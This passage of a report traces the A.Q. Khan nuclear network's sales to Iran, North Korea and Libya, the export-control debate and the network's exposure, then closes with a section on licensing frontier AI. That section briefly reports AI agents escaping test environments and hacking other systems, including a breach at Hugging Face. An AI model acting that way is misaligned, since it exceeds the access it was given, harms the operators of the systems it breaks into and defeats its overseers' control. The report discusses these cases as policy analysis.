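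The company's owner said that most of the necessary materials were available in Iran, but magnets were not. He obtained 150 and tried to order tens of thousands more, but the supplier cancelled. The contract ended in March 2003.

Iran might also have received help with weapons. The network gave it a 15-page document on turning uranium gas into metal and casting it, which Iran said it had never asked for. Iran denies receiving a weapon design, but Albright and Hinderstein remain suspicious because the network supplied one to Libya and had offered one to Iraq in 1990. Iraqi officials feared a sting operation and asked for a sample, but former leaders of the Iraqi program said none ever came.

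Iran made most of its later centrifuges itself. It produced parts in workshops that mostly belonged to its military industry, and bought materials and equipment abroad through its own illicit procurement. By 2023 it had developed at least ten models over four generations, according to RUSI. In June 2025 its plants held nearly 22,000 centrifuges.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's three known enrichment plants in June 2025. The strikes destroyed or disabled all the centrifuges installed there, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank that Albright heads. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports that the institute saw "no identifiable route" to making weapon-grade uranium at those plants.

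The uranium is harder to account for. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that when the strikes began, Iran had 9,875 kg of enriched uranium, including 441 kg enriched to as much as 60 percent. Enriching uranium to that level takes nearly all the enrichment work that a bomb requires. In June 2026 the IAEA could not give the current size or location of this stock, though satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the tunnels where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium.

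The number of centrifuges is just as uncertain. Inspectors have had no access to the workshops that make and assemble them since February 2021, so Iran may have machines that it had not yet installed when it was bombed. It may also have a plant to install them in. On June 12, 2025, the day the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started first. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

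The fighting resumed on February 28, 2026, and nuclear sites came under attack again. In early June Iran let inspectors into its power plant at Bushehr, but not into any of the plants bombed in 2025. In November the IAEA was still asking Iran to take "incremental steps" toward inspections (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). At the IAEA's board meeting on November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

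The strikes set Iran's program back much further than any export control had. But Iran kept the knowledge its engineers had gained over almost four decades, and the strikes ended most of the inspections that had shown other governments what it was doing.

### North Korea

North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges and some measuring equipment around 2000, by the usual estimate. Musharraf gave much the same number in his 2006 memoir, but he had reason to present the sale as small and as Khan's own doing, and nobody outside Pakistan and North Korea has been able to check the number. The published evidence does not establish who arranged the deal or when the main meetings took place.

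In 2006 North Korea still denied having a centrifuge program. American officials suspected that it was close to finishing a plant with thousands of machines, but other governments and independent experts doubted this. In 2010 North Korea showed an enrichment plant to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the U.S. weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, who saw what appeared to be about 2,000 working centrifuges.

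Two dozen machines would be just over 1 percent of that number. If the estimate is right, North Korea used Khan's centrifuges as samples and made the rest itself, with parts and materials it bought abroad. Even a few samples can be useful, because engineers can take them apart and test their own copies against them. Khan may also have given North Korea drawings or the names of suppliers without leaving a trace outsiders could find.

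North Korea may have sold to the network as well as bought from it. RUSI states that North Korea supplied nuclear material to Libya through Khan, but the IAEA's 2008 report leaves open where Libya's uranium gas came from.

North Korea is still expanding its enrichment program. A new building at its Yongbyon nuclear complex could hold up to 28 centrifuge cascades, and an annex at a second site, Kangson, has started operating, according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). North Korea also put up an extension to the original Yongbyon plant between mid-September and late October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026). The IAEA relies mainly on satellite images, which show the size of a building but not how many centrifuges are inside.

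North Korea makes plutonium in a reactor at Yongbyon, so it could have had nuclear weapons without Khan. Centrifuges, which enrich uranium, gave it a second source of bomb material that is easier to hide than a reactor.

### Did they need Khan?

Albright and Hinderstein argue that even drawings and a few components let Iran skip many difficult research steps. A team that starts from a proven design does not have to find out which ideas fail. They also think Libya could have been making significant amounts of highly enriched uranium by the late 2000s if it had continued its program and nobody had exposed the network.

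Kemp doubts that most states need such help. His 2014 paper draws on the history of twenty countries and on studies that the American and British governments had kept secret. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he counts 21 centrifuge programs and mentions interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. More than a dozen countries, among them Italy and Sweden, developed the technology independently. Kemp concludes that technology was a barrier in the 1950s, but that the barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing tools became good enough to make a basic centrifuge.

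This is strong evidence that foreign help is not always necessary, but weaker evidence about any particular country. The programs Kemp studied belonged to states that had decided to try, and some, such as Sweden, had excellent engineers. His claim that the basic centrifuge is within reach of "nearly all states" covers many that have never tried to build one. The experience of Khan's customers can't settle the question either, because nobody can know how each would have done without him.

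Much of the disagreement between Albright and Kemp is about speed. Kemp asks whether a state could eventually build a centrifuge, while Albright asks how soon. An early study by the American company Union Carbide suggests that both have a point. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, the study found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant, but would need help from more experienced countries to do so quickly.

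It is hard to say how many years Khan's help saved Iran. Inspectors first saw Iranian centrifuges in February 2003, about 16 years after the first delivery, and Iran says it left the P-2 drawings unused for six of those years. Iran's progress was slow for a country with a proven design. It might have been much slower without one, but Albright and Hinderstein don't estimate the difference.

Other analysts think the buyer's abilities mattered more than the seller's goods. Some point to tacit knowledge, the skill that engineers acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. A drawing gives the shape of a part, but a technician still has to learn how to assemble the machine and what to do when it shakes. Others emphasize state capacity, a government's ability to recruit competent people, coordinate them and keep a long project going. According to RUSI, much of Libya's equipment barely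 made it out of the packing crates.

Kemp largely agrees about Libya. He thinks the remaining difficulty is running a research and development program, and that Libya, possibly along with Iraq, was limited by its own political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions. Iran and North Korea turned modest purchases into large programs, while Libya did little with a more generous offer. Such different results from the same supplier also suggest that the supplier was not decisive.

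Libya's 10,000-machine order is a poor test of its abilities, however. The parts had been arriving for only a year, the rotating ones were missing, and some of Khan's merchandise was so bad that he had to send replacements. The P-1 is a better test, because Libya had 20 assembled machines and parts for 200 more, yet after almost five years it had not finished a cascade of nine. Moving the equipment caused some delay, but most of those years had passed before the move. Albright and Hinderstein's forecast therefore looks optimistic about Libya, unless the network's technicians had largely run the plant for it.

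That was roughly what the network offered. Libya had turned Khan down in 1984 because it doubted its abilities, then ordered a complete plant when he offered one with training and continuing technical help. Kemp's argument does not fully account for this. A state that could in theory build a centrifuge alone may never try, but it may go ahead if a seller promises to do the hard part.

The network probably mattered most to Iran, which could use a proven design and had the institutions to develop it further. It may have helped North Korea in the same way, but the evidence is too limited to say how much. For Libya, it mainly led to an expensive, unsuccessful attempt to develop nuclear weapons.

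### What each view implies for controlling supply

If Albright is right, stopping a set of drawings or a shipment can delay a program by years. Other governments can use that time to negotiate or to find a plant while it is still small. Controls would be worth the effort even if they never completely stopped a determined state. Drawings would deserve more attention than most hardware because a workshop can reuse them.

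Kemp thinks governments have relied too heavily on such controls. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he considers it "misguided" to believe that most countries could develop nuclear arms only by importing the equipment. He wants governments to look at why states want nuclear weapons. That means reducing the threat to states that feel threatened and, for states that want prestige, making nuclear weapons shameful, as has partly happened with chemical weapons.

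Most countries that learned to build centrifuges never built a bomb. Kemp attributes this partly to their economic and security ties with countries that oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. Those ties gave them something to lose, as a licence does for a power company. North Korea had few such ties, so it had less to lose.

If a state's own capacity determines whether its nuclear program succeeds, supply controls work best against states like Libya, which are also the least likely to succeed if the controls fail. Kemp accepts this in part, saying that technology barriers can make a state's internal weaknesses worse. The most dangerous sale to such a state would be a complete plant with experts to run it, so governments would need to monitor engineers and training courses as well as cargo. Export officials find that harder because customs cannot inspect the advice an engineer gives abroad.

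American nuclear specialists have disagreed since 1945 over whether to control supply or change states' motives, and Jenkins, who reviewed Kemp's paper, doubted that one article would settle the question. Iran's attempt to buy magnets is consistent with both views. The cancelled order probably slowed work on the P-2, as Albright would expect, but Iran still developed a series of centrifuges, as Kemp would expect of a state determined to have them.

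## What exposed the network, and what was done afterward?

British and American intelligence agencies knew by 2000 that A.Q. Khan was running an international sales network, but they did not act against it until October 2003. By then Iran and North Korea had received centrifuges, and Libya had documents on how to make a nuclear weapon. The agencies held back for different reasons at different times.

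### Why it took so long

In the 1980s the United States knew a lot about Khan's purchases for Pakistan and chose to do little. In December 1979, as Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski wrote to President Carter that policy toward Pakistan "cannot be dictated by our nonproliferation policy." The Arms Control Association's *Turning a Blind Eye Again?* describes what followed. The Reagan administration obtained $3.2 billion in aid for Pakistan and a six-year waiver of sanctions. American diplomats sent Turkey dozens of protests about electrical parts going to Pakistan, but the United States would not officially acknowledge Turkey's role, because doing so would have required it to cut off military aid to a NATO ally. In 1985 Congress passed a law penalizing Pakistan if it had a nuclear bomb. A former deputy director of the CIA said Pakistan had one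 by 1987, but the US government did not apply the law until 1990, after the Soviets had left Afghanistan.

That policy concerned Khan as a buyer, but it also left his suppliers in business when he began to sell. The agencies knew much less about his sales than about his purchases. According to Albright and Hinderstein, Western intelligence suspected by the early 1990s that Pakistan was helping Iran's centrifuge program, and governments did little to stop it. British intelligence picked up only occasional clues during that decade. The network made its main deliveries to Iran in these years, so it probably completed its most damaging sale before anyone outside understood the network well.

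From 2000 the agencies waited for a different reason. They knew enough to act but wanted to know more. In April 2000 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, reported that enrichment equipment was being supplied to a Middle Eastern customer, thought to be Libya, and linked the supply to Khan. By September it was warning that the network was moving to mass production. In March 2002 it reported that Khan was working through associates in Dubai and had his own production in Malaysia. Britain put off action so that the agencies could learn how far the network reached and what its other customers had bought. In January 2003 the committee was becoming particularly concerned about Libya's progress.

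Former CIA director George Tenet defended the same approach in his memoirs, which *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) quotes at length. Tenet argued that an agency that acts on its first scrap of evidence removes only the top of a network and lets it rebuild. The CIA meant to watch Khan closely enough in the meantime that he could do little harm. But he still did some, since Libya received its uranium gas and the weapon documents between 2000 and early 2002.

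*Fallout*, a book by the investigative journalists Collins and Frantz, calls the eventual action "too little, too late." The criticism is strongest for the 1980s and 1990s, when governments had chances to close down suppliers and follow up suspicions about Iran. It is harder to judge for the last three years. If the agencies had moved against the network in 2000, the Malaysian factory might never have opened, but they would have had less evidence to present to Libya and Pakistan, and Khan's associates might have carried on without him.

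### From Taranto to Tripoli

Tenet later said that spies had penetrated the network over several years and identified its front companies, finances and factories on three continents. One source may have been Urs Tinner, the Swiss technician at the Malaysian factory. Kerr (2006) relays a report by the journalist Ron Suskind that the CIA had recruited Tinner, who told the agency about the shipment to Libya. That fits Tinner's claim to have helped end the Libyan program. The American government has kept its methods secret. *Case Study*, the Libya chapter of a 2005 report by a presidential commission on intelligence, says only that a variety of innovative collection efforts led to the ship.

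In March 2003, as the Iraq War began, Libya opened talks with the British. Saif Qadhafi, son of the Libyan leader Muammar Qadhafi, and Musa Kusa, Libya's intelligence chief, told them that Libya wanted to "clear the air" about its weapons programs. Stephen Kappes of the CIA and a British colleague met Libyan officials in April, May and August. Kappes and his colleague insisted each time on seeing the programs for themselves, but left without an agreement. In September Muammar Qadhafi told Kappes that he wanted to "clean the file." He became angry when Kappes raised inspections, though he said that "visits" by experts might be acceptable.

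The Americans expected a seizure to alert Khan, so before making one they approached Pakistan's ruler, Pervez Musharraf. On September 25, 2003, in a New York hotel room, Tenet showed Musharraf blueprints that should have been in a vault in Islamabad. Tenet presented the matter as theft from Pakistan, telling Musharraf that Khan had sold the country's secrets to the highest bidders. Khan was a national hero, and Pakistanis were more likely to turn against him for betraying his country than for spreading nuclear technology.

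About a week later the BBC China, which had loaded its cargo in Dubai and passed through the Suez Canal, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. By one account cited by RUSI, American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted, and US military trucks took them to a guarded warehouse nearby. The ship's papers listed the contents of the five containers as "used machine parts." This was the fourth shipment from the Malaysian factory, so the first three had presumably got through.

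On October 7 a British intelligence officer told the Libyans about the seizure. They replied that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. But they now agreed to let in a team of American and British experts, who arrived on October 19. Many of the Libyans the team met did not seem to know who had authorized the visit, and some apparently suspected that Qadhafi was testing their loyalty. When the experts left ten days later, they were sure that Libya was still hiding part of its nuclear work.

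Kappes and his British colleague presented more evidence in late November. During a second visit, from December 1 to 12, Libya admitted that it had a nuclear weapons program and had obtained weapon designs from Khan, but it still resisted saying so publicly. At a meeting in London on December 16, Libya's draft statement did not mention that the country possessed banned weapons, and negotiators needed six hours to agree on the substance. Two days later Prime Minister Tony Blair telephoned Qadhafi to press for a clear text. Libya's foreign minister announced the decision on December 19. In January 2004 an American military aircraft flew out the uranium gas and the most important centrifuge parts, and a ship took the bulkier equipment in March.

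Pakistan moved more slowly. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage brought Musharraf further evidence on October 6, but Khan did not confess on television until February 4, 2004. Musharraf pardoned him but kept him under house arrest. The war in Afghanistan had made Pakistan an important ally again, and the United States lifted its nonproliferation sanctions and began a large aid program even though Musharraf would not let outsiders question Khan. A Pakistani court ended the house arrest in 2009, and Khan died in 2021.

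### How far the seizure changed Libya's course

The timing suggests that the seizure mattered a great deal. Libya had refused inspections since April but let the experts in 12 days after hearing that it had lost the cargo. *Case Study* calls the operation a "critical factor" in Libya's decision to open its programs. Tobey, a former White House official who worked on nonproliferation, says the seizure helped convince the Libyans that they could not have succeeded even if they had kept trying.

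But Libya had been looking for a settlement for years. Martin Indyk, who led secret American talks with Libya in 1999, wrote that Libya offered to end its weapons programs that May. The Americans were more interested in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and did not take up the offer. UN sanctions and bad management had damaged Libya's economy, which grew by less than 1 percent a year on average between 1992 and 1998, and Qadhafi wanted foreign investment in the oil industry. The nuclear program was also making little progress, which *Case Study* lists among the possible reasons for abandoning it.

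Some American officials credited the Iraq War for Libya's decision. Libya made its approach as the invasion began and announced its decision six days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. The war may well have hastened Qadhafi's decision, but it cannot explain the 1999 offer or the weapons talks that Britain had opened in 2002.

Libya kept buying despite these pressures, and the BBC China's cargo was on its way while Kappes was meeting Qadhafi. Libya may have hoped to trade away part of its program and keep the rest, as it did with chemical weapons. After Qadhafi fell in 2011, the new government found several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent that he had never declared. The seizure made it harder to hold back centrifuges in the same way, because the Libyans could not tell what else the agencies knew. It probably affected how much Libya disclosed, and how soon, more than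 it affected whether Libya wanted a deal.

### Few trials and short sentences

The people who supplied Libya faced surprisingly mild punishment. Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer, and Gerhard Wisser, who ran the South African company where Daniel Geiges worked, were accused of organizing the South African part of Libya's order.

| Person | Country | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gotthard Lerch | Germany | First trial collapsed in 2006; sentence of five and a half years in 2008, after a plea agreement |
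| Gerhard Wisser | South Africa | Guilty plea in 2007; 18 years, suspended, with three years of supervision |
| Daniel Geiges | South Africa | Guilty plea in 2008; 13 years, suspended |
| Johan Meyer | South Africa | Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2004 and used him as a witness |
| Urs, Marco and Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | Convictions in 2012; 50 months, 41 months and a suspended 24 months |
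| B.S.A. Tahir | Malaysia | No trial; detention from 2004 to 2008 |
| A.Q. Khan | Pakistan | No trial; pardon in 2004, house arrest until 2009 |

At the time of the congressional hearing published as *A.Q. Khan's Nuclear Wal-Mart* (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, 2007), investigators had publicly identified some 40 people who worked with Khan, but only a handful were in prison. Mark Fitzpatrick, who edited the IISS study of the nuclear black market, explained that intelligence often falls short of the standard of proof in court, and that the network had broken no law in some countries. David Albright testified that prosecutors in different countries rarely worked together, although each could see only part of the business.

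Intelligence work can also hinder a trial. In November 2007 the Swiss government ordered the destruction of much of the evidence against the Tinners. It announced this the following May, saying the files contained nuclear weapon designs that could be dangerous in the wrong hands. American officials had reportedly urged the destruction, and critics suspected that the real aim was to hide the family's work for the CIA. The investigating magistrate complained that the government had interfered with justice. Copies of some files later turned up in the prosecutors' own archive, and the case ended in a plea agreement.

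Both explanations for the destruction may be true. If Urs Tinner did tell the CIA about the shipment, a lighter sentence was reasonable in return. But a foreign businessman considering a similar offer would have noticed only that members of the network were released.

### Designs that nobody can recall

The Swiss government could destroy its own copies of the designs but could not know who else had them. Libya's centrifuges were easier to deal with because they could be counted and shipped away. The IAEA reported in 2008 that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, which makes it easier to use and pass on. The agency found the material on weapon design more disturbing than the material on centrifuges. Analysts who studied the Swiss case reported that the Tinners' computers had held plans for a more compact weapon than the one in the plans Libya received.

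Albright told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that Khan had prepared packages of equipment and documents, each covering one step toward a bomb, and that nobody knew who still had them. Smugglers have a reason to keep such files secret, because they can't sell a design that anyone can download. Albright therefore thought the remaining copies were worth tracking down. Recovering one might keep it from a customer, but inspectors could not certify that it was the last one.

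Libya's failure with the P-1 suggests that the files alone would not give a government a working plant. They would be more useful to a state with experienced engineers, or to a new supplier who could have the parts made elsewhere, as Khan did.

### New rules for old gaps

Governments knew by early 2004 which weaknesses the network had used, and they introduced or extended several controls in response.

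In April 2004, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which required all states to outlaw help for anyone outside government who sought nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also obliged countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates to control the kind of trade that the network had run through them. The United Arab Emirates passed an export control law in 2007, and Malaysia passed one in 2010.

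The resolution has no system for checking whether states enforce the laws they pass. Fitzpatrick told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in 2007 that the follow-up had been "feeble to the point of negligence," and he wanted the Security Council to assign verification to the IAEA. The council has instead kept a committee that collects reports from governments and arranges help for them. In 2022 it extended the committee's mandate to 2032.

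In 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a catch-all provision to its guidelines to cover goods like the Malaysian parts, which were not on any control list that applied to the factory. In 2007 Fitzpatrick reported that too many countries exempted goods in transit or in free trade zones, where the network had repackaged its cargo.

Albright described a harder problem to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. A trading company gives an honest manufacturer a believable purpose for an item, buys it and sends it on, sometimes through a second trading company. The manufacturer suspects nothing, so the catch-all rule doesn't apply. Albright thought that under existing arrangements manufacturers could probably prevent this only by refusing to deal with trading companies, and that few were willing to. Refusing would mostly hurt honest trade.

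According to Tobey, American officials before 2003 too often tracked illicit shipments but failed to stop them because the goods moved faster than the diplomacy. The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), which President Bush announced in May 2003, was meant to speed up the response. Members agree in advance to stop suspicious cargo under their own laws, to name contacts and to practice together. The initiative creates no new legal powers and has no secretariat, as the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* notes. It grew from 11 countries to 105 by 2018. Malaysia joined in April 2014, according to NTI. In 2013 China, India and Pakistan were among the states still outside it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

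American officials have often cited the BBC China seizure as proof that the PSI works. Boese concludes in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* that the initiative did not lead to the seizure, and Tenet wrote that the two had "almost nothing" to do with each other. Kappes disagrees and says the PSI made it possible to bring the ship into harbor. Tobey takes the sensible middle position that the agencies would almost certainly have stopped the ship anyway, but that it was easier to get help from Germany and Italy because they were founding members. The initiative was only four months old and could not have identified which ship to stop.

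The later record of the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) is difficult to assess. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States claimed 11 successful interceptions by May 2005 and more than 30 by July 2006, but gave few details. The cases that officials described in 2008 were mostly refusals of export licenses, transfers and overflights, as Boese reports in *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed*. These refusals were useful, though ordinary export control might have achieved some of them. *Putting PSI into Perspective* (Cirincione and Williams, 2005) calls the initiative a valuable extension of export control and not a "silver bullet."

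A navy that wants to board a ship on the high seas still generally needs consent from the country where the ship is registered. A 2005 international agreement on such boardings came into force in 2010, but it binds only the states that have joined it.

Iran and Libya had bought centrifuges while under basic safeguards agreements. After 2003 the IAEA and many governments pressed for wider use of the Additional Protocol. The number of states with one in force rose from about 40 at the end of 2003 to 137 in 2024. Since 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has generally required states to adopt the protocol before they can buy enrichment technology, though states under a regional inspection system, such as Brazil and Argentina, have an alternative.

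Much of what Khan's network bought was dual-use or unlisted, so states would not have had to report it under the Additional Protocol. Blackford proposed adding certain dual-use exports to the reports. He also noted that the IAEA has little authority to investigate weapons work that involves no nuclear material, such as studying a warhead design. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily for two periods and stopped both times, most recently in February 2021.

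Pakistan's parliament passed a new export control law in September 2004. Earlier rules had exempted the defense ministry's agencies and let an official of the Export Promotion Bureau waive the rules for any company. According to Lin's *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls*, the new law set up a licensing and oversight system, required exporters to keep records, and allowed up to 14 years in prison, a fine of 5 million rupees (about $86,500) and the loss of all property. The foreign minister said the law would not apply to past acts, so it did not affect Khan.

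The law might not have stopped Khan anyway. Lin found no sign that he had relied on the old loopholes. A customs officer who would not have dared to open a crate from Khan's laboratory in 2000 needed the government's support more than a longer list of penalties. Pakistan now has rules that its government could enforce against a successor to Khan, and the embarrassment of 2004 gave it a reason to do so.

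### Delay and prevention

Successful export controls leave little evidence. Blackford points out that a success is often a mid-level official refusing a license, while a failure makes headlines. Nobody can say how many governments gave up on a centrifuge program because they could not buy the equipment, or never thought of starting one.

Libya provides some direct evidence that controls raised the cost. It had to deal with poor suppliers and pay high prices, and Tobey writes that it could not get some critical technologies at all. Kappes, who negotiated with the Libyans, thought that controls and treaties had helped to persuade them to give up. American estimates also give a rough idea of how much analysts thought a willing seller was worth. In 1999 they judged that Libya could have a nuclear weapon by 2015. Two years later, having learned about foreign help, they moved the date forward to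 2007, a difference of:

2015 − 2007 = 8 years

The estimate was wrong, however. *Case Study* finds that 2007 was unrealistic because the analysts had ignored Libya's difficulties in putting the equipment to use, and it attributes the error to a habit of treating purchases as capabilities. The eight years therefore reflect what analysts feared. The network's actual effect on Libya's schedule was probably much smaller.

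In 2012, a panel of experts monitoring UN sanctions reported that the sanctions were slowing Iran's purchases of some critical items, while enrichment continued. Iran had built a buying operation at least as large as Khan's network, according to Fitzpatrick, and it used the methods Khan had developed in the 1970s.

Between 2009 and 2012, for example, Sihai Cheng, a Chinese businessman, sold Iran more than 1,000 pressure sensors made by the American company MKS Instruments. Enrichment plants use such sensors to measure the pressure of the uranium gas. A sales manager at the company's Shanghai subsidiary obtained American export licenses by giving false names for the buyers, much as GAO's investigators obtained licenses for companies that did not exist. In 2016 an American court sentenced Cheng to nine years in prison, a tougher penalty than most of Khan's associates received, but the sensors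 had reached Iran years earlier.

Reports from manufacturers might have caught such a scheme sooner. After 2003 the IAEA began asking companies in several countries to pass on suspicious inquiries. A single fax asking for a price may look innocent, but the IAEA can notice when the same buyer approaches firms in three countries under different names. Fitzpatrick told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that some governments were reluctant to cooperate because the agency keeps the information confidential, even from the officials who decide on licenses. Companies also have mixed motives, since reporting a customer usually means losing the sale.

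Pakistan apparently also kept buying for its own weapons program. An official at a European company told Albright that the pace of Pakistan's illicit orders did not change after Khan's arrest. Breaking up the network had removed a seller, but buyers could still go to individual dealers.

International support for the controls on Iran and North Korea has since weakened. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea. Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, then set up a replacement outside the UN. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions on Iran that the 2015 nuclear deal had lifted, including a ban on nuclear-related sales. Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. A Chinese dealer who sells centrifuge materials to Iran may therefore break a UN rule that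 the Chinese government does not recognize. Smuggling cases often reach court years after the sale, as Cheng's did, so there is little public evidence of what Iran and North Korea bought in 2025 and 2026.

Iran and North Korea built large enrichment programs despite export controls, so controls do not reliably prevent a determined state from enriching uranium. They can delay it, and the value of the delay depends on how governments use the time. With Libya, governments used it to gather evidence and negotiate, and the program ended. With Iran, they reached the 2015 deal, which limited enrichment for several years. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then gradually stopped complying. North Korea tested a plutonium bomb in 2006, while other governments were still arguing about its centrifuges.

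Albright, Brannan and Stricker, in *Detecting and Disrupting Illicit Nuclear Trade after A.Q. Khan*, worry that too many successes have come from the last line of defense: military attacks, seizures and special intelligence operations. They would rather rely on trade controls, inspections and alert companies. The BBC China case supports their concern, since three earlier shipments from the same factory had left without trouble and spies stopped the fourth. But better trade controls would not have made the spies unnecessary, because the paperwork described ordinary machine parts for a company in Dubai.

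According to a RUSI commentary, no network quite like Khan's came to light in the two decades after the seizure. The commentary names North Korea as a possible successor. North Korea has its own centrifuges and weapon designs, needs money, and helped Syria build a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007. In 2003 Tenet could take his evidence to Musharraf, who had the power and a reason to stop Khan. In North Korea there would be nobody like that to approach, because the country's leaders would probably have approved any sale of nuclear technology themselves.

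## Whom would an AI license bind?

Nuclear licensing gave American regulators power over companies such as FirstEnergy, which could lose the right to run its reactor, but it gave no one power over Khan's customers. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licenses. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license the developers of advanced general-purpose models.

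Congress passed neither proposal. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government when they trained certain powerful models and to share their safety test results, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25*. The order did not require companies to get a license, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the legal research group LawAI, concluded that a full licensing system would almost certainly need a new law. It also listed existing powers, including export controls, that might achieve part of the same result. The Commerce Department used export controls in roughly this way in June 2026.

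### What a license could require

An AI license could apply before a developer trains a model, before it releases one, or both, like the separate permits to build and run a reactor. Permission to train is harder to design, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists. The regulator would have to judge the developer's plans and precautions. Before release, the regulator could test the model itself, for example on whether it helps people break into computer systems.

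Approval at release comes too late if a model does damage while its developer is still testing it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to Reuters (December 2026). Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over one such breach, at the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

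A license could also require the developer to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* puts the cost of training a frontier model at close to $1 billion, so a foreign government may find it much cheaper to steal one. A license that applied only at release would not protect the most tempting targets, which are models that the developer uses internally and has not yet released.

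Finally, the developer would have to report serious incidents, and the regulator could order it to stop training a model or take it offline. A regulator can do this fairly easily while the developer runs the model on its own computers and customers reach it over the internet. It cannot do much about copies that other people already have.

Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to license models or companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that regulation should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. A regulator that licensed companies could check their security and internal use of AI without having to approve every new model.

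### The rules of late 2026

Most rules for frontier developers do not require them to get permission. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to register with the state, publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits, which start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

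The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to notify the European Commission and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to test models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher, according to The Next Web (August 2026). Developers do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model.

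| Rule | Type | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Reporting | Safety framework; incident reports within 15 days | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Registration and reporting | Registration; safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit | Yearly independent audit | Audits start in 2028 |
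| EU AI Act | Registration and reporting, with a power to restrict sale | Notice to the Commission; incident reports | Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
| White House joint commitment | Audit, by promise | Independent audits; internal controls | Six companies signed in September 2026 |
| US framework under Executive Order 14409 | Government testing, formally voluntary | Up to 30 days of government access before wider release | Final since August 2026, unpublished |
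| Export control on two Anthropic models | Permission | Export license before any foreign national could use them | Applied June 12–30, 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Permission | Approval before release | Bill in Congress |

Fines under the state laws are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company the law covers. The embarrassment of a public violation probably matters more than the fine.

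Reporting rules also depend on companies to recognize and disclose their own failures, as the NRC depended on FirstEnergy. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two cases from 2026, the RubyGems incident in May and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. OpenAI did not report the first and has not said whether it reported the second to the EU's AI Office. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the law is unclear about which incidents it covers. If so, a clearer definition would help, but officials would still struggle to notice when a company failed to report an incident.

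Audits give officials a second source of information. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with the White House to independent audits and stronger internal controls. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding," but the White House announced no way to enforce it. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House body called the SI Force told frontier developers in early December to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

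A register can become a license if officials start refusing entries. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, says this has happened in China, where the government can now veto AI products and control their output. It warns that American officials who approve models before release could demand similar concessions from developers.

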